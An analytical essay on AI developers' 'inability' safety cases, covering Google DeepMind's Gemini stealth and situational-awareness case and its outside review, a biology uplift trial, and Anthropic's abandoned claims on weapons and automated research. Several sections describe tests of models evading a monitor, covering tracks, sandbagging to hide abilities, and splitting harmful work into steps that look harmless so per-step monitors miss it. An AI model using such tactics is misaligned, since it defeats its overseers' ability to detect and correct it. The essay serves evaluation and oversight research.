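Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) set out the case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. The case's main claim is that the model, when used inside the company, could not cause severe harm there even if it were misaligned, that is, pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The researchers considered three ways it might try: sabotaging code, sabotaging research and steering people's decisions.

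The first branch of the argument is that a model would need two things to cause severe harm: stealth matching that of the most skilled humans, and basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and how its developer is using it. The second branch is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. The stealth requirement is based on a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

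Five tests measured stealth, with human scores for comparison. In one, Gemini had to spot an opportunity for subversion, take it, and alter or delete the traces. In another, it had to phrase prohibited content so that an automated monitor would miss it. It did poorly on both. A third test required breaking rules strategically over a long series of steps. On two of the five tests, however, the model outscored the humans. In the test that involved steering people's decisions, current models swayed people without detection 35 to 56 percent of the time. Google DeepMind itself warned readers to take the human scores "with a pinch of salt".

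Eleven more tests measured situational awareness. In most of them, the model worked on a Linux computer and could complete its task only by noticing and changing a restriction in a configuration file. Gemini did not do this reliably.

### What the external reviewers found

Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified its top claim before they began and could comment on a draft. Some had never worked on a safety case. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, a standard way to counter the bias of people who write their own safety cases.

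For each claim, they asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the narrow claims that Gemini does not show top human stealth on these tests or reliably display the particular kind of awareness they measure. They found only weak support for the claims that matter for safety, which are that Gemini lacks these abilities in actual use. The failures fit those claims, but equally fit a model that would do better with memory, other tools or several sessions to learn about its surroundings. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable but its outputs "not directly useful", so the ratings are best read as organized judgment.

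The number of tests was also misleading. Nine of the eleven awareness tests required the same insight about a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. Failing eleven independent tests would rule out success rates above 24 percent, but failing three would rule out only rates above 63 percent. Among the stealth tests, the reviewers thought that covering tracks and evading the monitor provided real evidence, but a poor score for strategic rule-breaking could just as easily reflect weak planning.

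Google DeepMind acknowledged that sandbagging could distort the results, but the reviewers found no argument for ruling it out and no technique to counter it. This is a particular problem in a test of situational awareness, because a model with that ability would also have the means to hide it. The tests record only what a model did, so they can't distinguish a model that failed to notice the configuration file from one that noticed it and left it alone.

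The reviewers dispute the first branch with historical examples. Besides the CrowdStrike outage, they cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that released faulty code on August 1, 2012. Within 45 minutes it had sent more than four million orders to the market, and it lost over $460 million. Neither disaster required stealth. CrowdStrike is the stronger example. The case doesn't define severe harm, so the reviewers supply their own definition, with a financial threshold of $1 billion. Knight Capital lost less than half of that, while one estimate put the cost of the CrowdStrike outage at $2 billion or more in Britain alone.

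Both were accidents, and a model acting on purpose may also have to hide its intentions. But a harmful change that looks like an honest mistake needs little hiding, and if a later investigation exposes the model, the victims have already been harmed. The reviewers add that the surrounding software can supply some of what the model lacks. The model can learn about its situation from instructions and stored notes, and a long chain of steps that each look harmless can get past monitors that examine each step alone.

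They also looked for the conditions under which the case would stop being valid, and found none that anyone could check. Google DeepMind informally extended the case to the model's immediate successors over about four months, but did not say what behavior or test result would end it sooner. This omission is serious because the company is working to remove the inability on which the case depends.

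The reviewers also praised the case for making a clear claim that avoids the harder problem of proving a model's aims are good, and for being unusually open about its structure and some of its weaknesses. They called the tests thoughtful and the decision to release them commendable. They attributed the gaps to the state of the field, not to one company. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. If it was research, some of the criticism is about things it was not meant to do.

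In August 2026, two of the reviewers and four colleagues tried to reuse the case for the fictional robotics company with the AI programmer. Their follow-up lists 18 doubts about the resulting draft. Eleven concern the inability branch, and the team had resolved none of those. One is that the stealth and awareness claims depend on the same kind of proxy test, so a flaw in the method could defeat both. The team had kept the branch as extra support, but they favor dropping it, partly because the draft relied on it while describing it elsewhere as flawed. They said many of the doubts would be fatal to an argument that relied on inability alone.

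### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Testing people is a more direct way to study misuse than testing the model. Researchers can measure uplift, the difference a model makes to a person, by giving some people the model, withholding it from others and comparing the two groups. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The trial used safe stand-in tasks to test skills of the kind needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

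The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They received only safety training and, before the random assignment, four hours of instruction on using language models. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

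Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. People with models succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 percent, compared with 55.3 percent), but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

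The result surprised experts and experienced forecasters, who had predicted that 27 percent of people with models and 12 percent of those without would finish the core tasks. The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. It also gave researchers a measured baseline for beginners working without help.

The trial is much weaker evidence that the models made no difference. So few people finished that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that range would be substantial uplift. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified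 some of them, so even the participants who finished had not shown that they could carry out a whole project alone. The researchers warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

The choice of task greatly affects how much models appear to help novices. In Zhang's study, published in February 2026, novices with models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as those without. In the trial, published the same month, they were perhaps 1.4 times as successful at a laboratory bench. A developer that relied on computer-based tests alone would have overestimated how much these models helped novices in practice.

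Smaller trials provide even weaker evidence of inability. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a trial in which ten people planned the reconstruction of a virus with the company's new Beam model and ten with an existing model, Kimi K3. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. The whole difference came from three people, so it is weak evidence that Beam is less helpful. Even if all ten Beam users had scored zero, a true success rate as high as 26 percent would still have been possible. The exercise was also done only on paper, and Reflection says that it did not measure laboratory skill or show whether any plan would work.

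### How quickly the result dates

The laboratory trial was becoming outdated before it ended. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, according to METR, and participants got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in its later weeks. The paper appeared six months after the last session. Organizing such a trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, but companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The METR post proposes a new trial about every six months, with quicker tests in between.

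*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis from November 2026, suggests that the substance of the finding is also dated. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task required choosing the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 participants in the model group who had requested the correct pieces. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, which seemed to show that the others lacked manual skill. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41 percent.

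The models had often given wrong advice about which pieces to use, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The 41 percent figure is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the more careful workers. Still, bad advice explains some of what had looked like a lack of manual skill. Better models can correct that advice, though they might not easily replace missing skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, calls the evidence on laboratory uplift mixed.

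The trial may also have understated what the models of 2025 could do. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded a photograph for the model, although that could have helped them find out what had gone wrong. Someone with a year to practice and better tools might do considerably better. But participants who used the models more heavily did not do better at growing cells, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped much. A developer can fairly cite the trial as evidence about novices using mid-2025 models, but can't apply the result to a 2026 model without new evidence, or to trained biologists, whom the trial did not include.

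### Whether any test can set an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that even if behavioral testing were thorough enough to close these gaps, it could not set an upper limit on a model's abilities. A successful test shows that a model can do at least that much, but they argue that nobody has a principled way to tell whether evaluators have drawn out its best performance. More training, new scaffolding or a different way of using the model may succeed where everything else failed. A model can also learn from the material in front of it, so one that narrowly fails each part of a dangerous task might pick up what it lacks along the way.

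The best reply to this objection is that a safety case about misuse only has to show what particular people could get out of the model within a particular time. The objection would be decisive if the case had to show what the model could never do under any circumstances. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle establish the narrower claim if they are better at drawing out dangerous abilities than the attackers are. Evaluators may work with a version of the model that has no safety training, train it further for the dangerous task, and spend far more than an amateur could. If they still fail by a wide margin, an amateur will probably fail too.

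The reply depends on the evaluators keeping their advantage. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators lose most of it if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, because attackers can then train the model as well. OpenAI's extra training of gpt-oss, for example, could only use methods available in 2025, while attackers can use later ones. A state may also match the evaluators in skill and money. The state might not bother if the model is no better than human experts, since it can employ the experts, but it has more reason to once a model offers something new or makes an attack much cheaper.

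The reply does not work for scheming, the subject of the Gemini case, because there is no outside attacker whose effort evaluators can exceed. The model would be acting on its own, and it might use abilities that the evaluators failed to draw out. A failed test can therefore support a claim limited to a specific attacker, level of effort and expiry date, provided the evaluators went well beyond that effort. It gives much less support to a claim about what a model could do on its own initiative.

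## What happened to AI developers' inability claims in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic gave up two inability claims in 2025 and 2026. In May 2025 it stopped ruling out that its best model could help people make known biological weapons, and in November 2026 it stopped claiming that AI had not yet accelerated its research to the threshold it had set. It still holds that its models fall short of its threshold for new kinds of weapon, though it has reworded that threshold. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly accelerated its own progress. Anthropic published its reasoning at several stages, so outsiders can see how the evidence for its claims weakened before it changed its position.

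### The prediction that inability arguments would fail

In February 2025 Buck Shlegeris, whose organization Redwood Research develops tests of control measures, predicted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". In the same article, Lawrence Chan of METR warned that developers were implicitly relying on low benchmark scores to justify their releases. Those scores were rising quickly. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions that people can't answer by searching the web, and models matched human performance on it within a year of its release. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks that OpenAI used in its safety testing, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75 percent on the task of correcting laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79 percent that human experts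 scored with internet access.

Chan expected developers to move from claiming that a model cannot do dangerous things to claiming that it cannot do them "given we're looking at it super hard", which is a control argument. He also thought they were "not at all" ready to make that argument, because tests of monitoring and other countermeasures were still rudimentary.

Shlegeris's prediction was right about known biological weapons. Anthropic stopped claiming inability in that area three months later, and OpenAI followed in July 2025. Inability claims about hacking lasted 14 months, until Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. But Anthropic's claim about automated research outlasted the prediction by nine months, and its claim about new weapons is still in place. Google DeepMind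 published its scheming inability case during the year in which Shlegeris expected such arguments to fail.

### Giving up the claim about known weapons

Anthropic gave up the claim about known weapons before any test clearly showed it was false. Its February 2026 Risk Report summarizes the evidence. In the experiment closest to real misuse, people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People who could use only the internet scored 25 percent. Those with Claude Opus 4, stripped of its safeguards, scored 63 percent, or 2.53 times as much. Those with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 percent.

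Anthropic had set its threshold at 2.8 times the score without a model, or 70 percent. Participants using Opus 4 scored 63 percent, and every participant still made critical mistakes. However, the margin of error was 13 percentage points, so the result didn't rule out a score above the threshold. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned the model over three days and found that it substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out the need for stronger safeguards on Opus 4, though it still could for Sonnet 4.

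OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer by itself. As a precaution, it treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

It is still unclear whether either system was dangerous. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to novices from models of that period. But Anthropic's later models soon scored much higher on written and computer-based tests. By February 2026 they had passed the company's threshold of 0.8 on both of its long virology tasks, with scores of 0.89 and 0.91. Claude Opus 4.6 also beat the human baseline on all four LAB-Bench tasks that Anthropic used. Waiting for a clear result in 2025 would have gained the company a few months at most.

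Giving up the claim early was also relatively easy because both companies had safeguards to rely on instead. The safeguards have faults too. Anthropic later disclosed that a gap in its filters had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### Sixteen employees and a score of 0.613

Anthropic's claim about automated research lasted longer. The worry is that AI systems could do the work of AI researchers and greatly speed up the development of their successors. Every other inability claim would then stop being true sooner, since each is true only until models improve enough.

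In the February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research in AI or other important fields, and was not very close to being able to. It rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low" and supported that rating almost entirely with an inability argument, that the model's capabilities were too limited.

The tests offered little support either. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most of one internal set of AI research tasks, so the set could no longer show what the model couldn't do. The designer of a second set had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence with an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, so the test could no longer rule out equivalence, though it didn't establish it. The model did still fail about half of the 45 harder problems in a public software engineering test, solving 21 on average.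 Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and thought the pace had been steady for about a year, but it had little confidence in that estimate.

This left a survey of 16 technical employees as the main evidence. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6, with better scaffolding and tools, was more than 50 percent likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the report, none of them thought so. They said the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task and didn't know enough about the organization to set priorities. They estimated that the model increased their productivity by 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent.

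Anthropic had given up its inability claim in biology even though the model scored below the threshold, but kept its claim in AI research after the model scored above one. Keeping the second claim is defensible, because a score above a rule-out threshold means more evidence is needed and doesn't settle whether the model has the capability, but it made the argument depend heavily on the opinions of 16 people.

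### METR's review of the February report

METR reviewed this part of the report in May 2026 and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. It objected to the survey's small sample, framing and limited answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one person's blank answer as a "no".

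Even 16 genuine answers would have left a lot of room for doubt. If Anthropic had drawn the 16 people at random, the formula for runs of failed tests would give an upper bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 17 percent

so as many as one in six technical employees might have disagreed with all of them. The yes-or-no question is a more serious problem. Someone who put the chance of replacement at 40 percent would have answered "no". The survey therefore couldn't distinguish 16 people who thought replacement was impossible from 16 who thought it almost as likely as not.

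METR objected to the argument itself, saying that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating all of it. A company whose researchers each get twice as much done may make discoveries much faster without replacing anyone, and the February argument didn't cover that possibility.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on what Anthropic presented. By May, METR had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any important field. The claim was probably true when Anthropic made it, but a reader of the report had no good way of knowing that. This was partly because the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, as METR noted in an updated version of the review.

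### From replacing researchers to doubling progress

By April 2026 Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated research to whether AI had compressed two years of progress into one. The system card for Mythos Preview reported that the model had improved on its predecessors by more than the earlier trend predicted. Anthropic attributed the extra gains to causes other than AI doing research and concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, though "with less confidence than for any prior model".

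Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the version of the threshold that took effect in July. A company meets it if it observes or expects progress at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if the acceleration plausibly comes from AI rather than from more computing power or other resources.

This rewording improved the threshold by covering the partial acceleration that METR thought the February argument had missed. It also counts expected acceleration, so the company doesn't have to wait until the doubling has happened. But the new threshold is harder to test. Evaluators can give a model a set of research tasks in an afternoon, whereas to find out whether progress has doubled, they need a long record of earlier models, a common scale for comparing them and a way to separate the effect of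 AI from the effect of hiring more people or buying more chips.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered its models as of July 15. The company acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was "less confident in this assessment" than before. According to ai.rud.is, models were scoring at or near the maximum on Anthropic's best task-based tests, and the company still rated the risk as low.

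Anthropic's remaining measures gave conflicting results. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* compares two results for Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic used internally. On a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, well above Mythos Preview at 54.8 percent and Mythos 5 at 50.3 percent. On a broad index of capabilities, it was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. The index alone would have shown almost no change in the skill that mattered most for this claim.

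### What the private version said about the factor of two

From August 12 to October 29, METR examined Anthropic's research from the inside. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and a private version of the August report, and interviewed about 15 employees, but had no access to the unreleased models themselves.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions of the August report differed. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the same document that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than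 two".

The public wording accurately described the central estimate, but a reader would reasonably take it to mean that some margin remained. In fact, 1.97 is only 1.5 percent below the threshold, and the uncertainty in any estimate of this kind is much larger than that. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

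### METR's estimate of the acceleration

METR published its own estimate on the same day. Most of the team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The part of this estimate that outsiders can check relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building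 AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Mythos appeared and no lasting change in pace. The recent unreleased models make that explanation hard to sustain, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An outsider who saw only product launches could have defended the claim for longer than people inside the company.

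METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, which supports Anthropic's explanation of the Mythos Preview results in April. By October 2026, though, METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. This is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on a figure.

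The public evidence alone is too weak to establish a doubling. METR had stronger evidence, but it explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of what its evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Readers had to trust the opinions of 16 employees in February and those of METR's staff in November. METR's staff are independent and had seen far more evidence, but METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

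### How much faster the researchers must be working

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power, and AI has so far sped up only the methods. For the total to double, she estimates, better methods must arrive two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power does not grow any faster, labor has to increase by the square of the speed-up:

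increase in effective labor = (2 to 3)² = 4 to 9 times

Cotra raises this to about 10, because new methods get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ideas. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Both figures are rough, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

If Cotra's reasoning is even approximately right, a threshold set at a doubling of overall progress gives a late warning, because AI will have multiplied researchers' output several times before a company passes it. In February, nine months before Anthropic gave up its claim, its staff had reported that their personal productivity had doubled. Such self-reports are unreliable, but a rise from 2 to 12 in eight months is unlikely to be only noise, even though the two polls asked different people in different ways.

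### Meeting a threshold by expectation

In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. The company explained that it was judging by its general pace of progress and by the models it expected to build, and that its current models had not shown such an acceleration.

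Based on the evidence METR described, Cotra thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. If Anthropic met the threshold only because it expected future acceleration, the claim in the August report may have been correct, and the threshold gave some warning, as the company intended. If progress had already doubled, the claim was false or nearly false for some time before Anthropic withdrew it. That delay was almost four months if the July models crossed the threshold, as METR thinks they may have.

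The published evidence doesn't settle this, since METR's plausible range runs from well below two to well above it. That uncertainty is a reason to think Anthropic should have given up the claim sooner. The developer bears the burden of proof in a safety case, so a developer that can't tell which side of a threshold it is on no longer has an inability argument. Anthropic applied that principle to known biological weapons in 2025, when it added safeguards in response to an ambiguous result. It took longer to apply it to automated research, where no ready-made set of filters could replace the claim.

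### New weapons and a narrower threshold

Anthropic's remaining inability claim in biology concerns weapons more destructive than any that exist, which could do far more damage than COVID-19. In February 2026 it judged that Opus 4.6 could not meaningfully help well-resourced groups produce such weapons, or help novices enough to produce them. Anthropic's only protection specific to this risk was to keep monitoring what its models could do. It rated the risk as low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

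Two months later it reached the same conclusion about Mythos Preview, even if the model were generally released, which it had decided not to do. It tested the model with expert red teams and two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. The system card lists several automated tests for known weapons but only one for new weapons. Nobody can write an answer key for a weapon that doesn't exist, so the claim rests largely on expert judgment.

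Originally, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" such groups. By the August report, Anthropic had changed the test to whether a model could "functionally substitute" for the scarce human experts the work requires. The new wording is narrower, because a model that let a team of specialists work twice as fast would help them significantly without replacing any of them.

There is a reasonable case for the change. "Significantly help" is vague enough that almost any model useful to biologists might qualify, and two evaluators could read it differently. In February, Anthropic had described the risk as an "inherently uncertain threat model", and both of its reworded thresholds are more specific than the old ones. If a shortage of experts prevents these weapons, it makes sense to test whether a model can make up for that shortage. Mowshowitz accepts this as a reasonable main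 scenario.

Mowshowitz objects to considering only that scenario, because a model might make such a weapon possible in some other way. He also worries about when companies change their rules. He expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Anthropic or any other leading developer would change the threshold or find another way around it. These policies were originally meant to make companies decide, before they had a product waiting for release, what they would do if a model reached a certain level. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes relax a rule, since rules that could never be relaxed would have to be weak from the start. But he wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a decision is pending.

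His criticism is strongest for the weapons threshold. Anthropic's rewording of that threshold removed some kinds of help from consideration, and every model since has stayed below it. By contrast, the reworded research threshold added a danger that the old argument had left out, and the company reported meeting it four months later. This doesn't show that Anthropic reworded the weapons threshold to keep its models below it, but the company could remove the doubt by also publishing how each new model would have fared under the old wording.

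Anthropic has since judged several models against the narrower threshold, most recently Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The history of the research claim adds weight to Mowshowitz's doubt that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump. Anthropic had a numerical index, years of earlier models for comparison and thousands of hours of daily use by its own staff to assess that claim, but it still couldn't say with confidence when it had crossed the research threshold. It has much less evidence for assessing claims about new weapons.

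### Google DeepMind's claim of no significant speed-up

Google DeepMind was still making an inability claim about automated research in October 2026. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that the company had found no significant acceleration of its progress from AI, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

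Anthropic had explained the Mythos Preview results in a similar way six months earlier, and METR's findings suggest that Anthropic was at least partly right at the time. The resemblance therefore doesn't count against Google DeepMind's explanation, but it suggests that such explanations can become outdated within months and that Google DeepMind should recheck its own for each new model.

The 88 percent figure is better evidence than a survey of opinions because the company can measure it repeatedly and anyone can see whether it rises or falls. But a person who approves a change after a few seconds may count the same as one who rewrites it, and the figure covers code, not decisions about what to try next.

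The steady index is harder to interpret. Its straight-line rise shows that progress hasn't accelerated, but not how much of that progress now depends on AI. If new methods get harder to find, as Cotra argues, a company needs more and more research effort to keep up the same pace, and AI could be supplying much of that extra effort.

This may explain an apparent contradiction. In an interview reported by The News International on November 29, in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. AI could contribute a great deal to those gains without raising their overall rate. The situation may also have changed after the October report, or Kavukcuoglu's wording may have been looser than the report's.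 Google DeepMind could settle the matter by publishing an updated index that includes its newest models.

### Signs that a claim is wearing out

Each of the following signs appeared in at least one of these cases while the developer was still making its inability claim, and an outside reader could have spotted most of them in published documents. None of them proves that a model has become dangerous. The claim about new weapons, for example, shows several of them and may still be true.

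- Models reach the top of the tests. Anthropic's internal research tasks had saturated by February 2026, nine months before it gave up the claim they were meant to support. The test may simply have been too easy, but a developer can't cite it as evidence of inability any longer. The problem is spreading: Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.
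- Opinion takes the place of measurement. The survey of 16 employees became the main evidence because the tests had stopped being informative. Expert judgment can be sound, but outsiders can't rerun it, and a yes-or-no question hides how close the experts are to changing their minds.
- The conclusion stays the same while confidence in it falls. Anthropic reported less confidence in its research claim in April and again in August, and gave the claim up in November.
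- The threshold changes. A new wording may be stricter, as with automated research, or looser, as with new weapons. The way to find out is to judge the same model by both versions.
- The claim gets narrower. In February Anthropic argued that its model was far from automating research, and by August it argued only that the acceleration was below a factor of two. A narrow claim can be more accurate than a broad one, but when a developer keeps retreating to narrower claims, the margin of safety is probably shrinking.

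## Monitoring an inability claim as capability grows

Anthropic's claim about automated research visibly weakened for most of the nine months before the company gave it up. A developer can shorten such a delay by deciding in advance what to measure, how often to measure it and which result will end the claim. It has to decide early because the lead time, which is the time needed to get a replacement protection working, may be months.

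### How much time a claim has left

To work out how much time is left, a developer needs a scale that covers both the model's present ability and the threshold. One option is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes a measurement of roughly this kind. METR, where Painter is policy director, spent months designing AI research tasks that would take experts from leading laboratories eight hours. The models did about as well as the experts had done after two hours.

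Suppose a model can complete hacking tasks that take an expert up to C hours, and the developer has set its threshold at T hours. Better elicitation could raise the model's ability g-fold, so the developer should treat it as g × C. If the ability of the developer's models doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

g × C × 2^(t/d)

Setting this equal to T and solving for t gives

time left = d × log2(T / (g × C))

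The logarithm is the number of doublings between the model's ability and the threshold, and d converts them into months. The claim stands only while

time left > retest interval + lead time

The developer has to add the time between tests to the lead time for building a replacement, because it may learn nothing new until the next test and, if that test goes badly, will still need the full lead time.

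Suppose a model can do four-hour tasks (C = 4), could do tasks twice as long with better elicitation (g = 2), and faces a threshold of 64 hours. It is three doublings away, since 64 / (2 × 4) = 8 = 2³. If ability doubles every four months, 12 months are left. With a test every three months and a lead time of four months, the developer needs more than seven months, so the claim stands. If ability doubles every two months, only six months are left and the claim has already expired, although the model is no more capable. The developer should then start on the replacement now rather than wait for another test.

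Even with the slower doubling, the claim will last only five more months. A test after three months would show nine months left. The next would show six, and the developer would have to start work.

The time left depends heavily on d. In this example, the British government's revised doubling time for AI's cyber capabilities, four months instead of eight, would cut it from 24 months to 12. Growth may also speed up. If each doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before, the three doublings take 4 + 3.2 + 2.6 months, or just under ten. The time left also falls by d months for every factor of two by which poor elicitation overstates g. If g is really 4 instead of 8, eight months are left at a constant four-month doubling time.

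The retest interval has to include the time to analyze and review the results. The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case took three months. A review of that length would raise the requirement in the example to ten months and leave a margin of two months.

The formula describes a developer's successive models. People can also do more with a single model after its release, by building tools for it and training it further. For a claim about one model, d is therefore the time these improvements take to double what people can do with it.

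### What to measure

Evaluators measure the distance to the threshold by giving the model harder and harder tasks until it fails. Painter contrasts this with the exploratory testing that developers often report in system cards, which doesn't establish an upper limit on the model's capability. If a model solves every task the evaluators have, its distance from the threshold is unknown, and the developer should treat that distance as zero until harder tasks are available. For models that can and do sandbag, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for either elicitation that overcomes the sandbagging or a conservative upper bound on the model's true score.

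Evaluators estimate the rate of growth by testing successive models, including unreleased ones, on the same scale. Leaving out unreleased models lowered METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. But a steady rate, like that of Google DeepMind's index, can hide a growing contribution from AI. Anthropic considered this possibility when it revised its research threshold in July 2026, and decided that the threshold would not be met if overall progress were constant or slowing, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. It reasoned that whatever was slowing progress might continue to offset the help from AI. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but a developer that watches only the overall rate will get little warning if the offsetting factors go away.

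The cost per success is the total spent on attempts and checking, divided by the number of successes. Evaluators should repeat the measurement at current prices, because Epoch AI's estimate that prices fall five- to tenfold a year is only a general trend. If prices fall tenfold a year, a task that costs five times an attacker's budget becomes affordable in about eight months, barely more than the seven months required in the example. The measured cost per success is too high if the expensive part was finding a method that someone has since published, and too low if evaluators leave out the cost of checking answers.

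Evaluators can measure how much expert help a model still needs by recording every hint, how long it took to give and what the person had to know. They may miss some of the help, because an expert who picks a promising problem or ignores a nonsensical answer contributes skill without typing a hint. The need for an expert can also disappear quickly once someone writes the useful hints into a guide or a program.

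Tools that appear after release are easier to track. Evaluators rerun the unchanged model with the best new tools and compare the scores to see how much of the allowance g people have already used. The sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues includes a one-year allowance for better prompting and scaffolding, and another for further training that uses more than a tenth of the original training's computing power.

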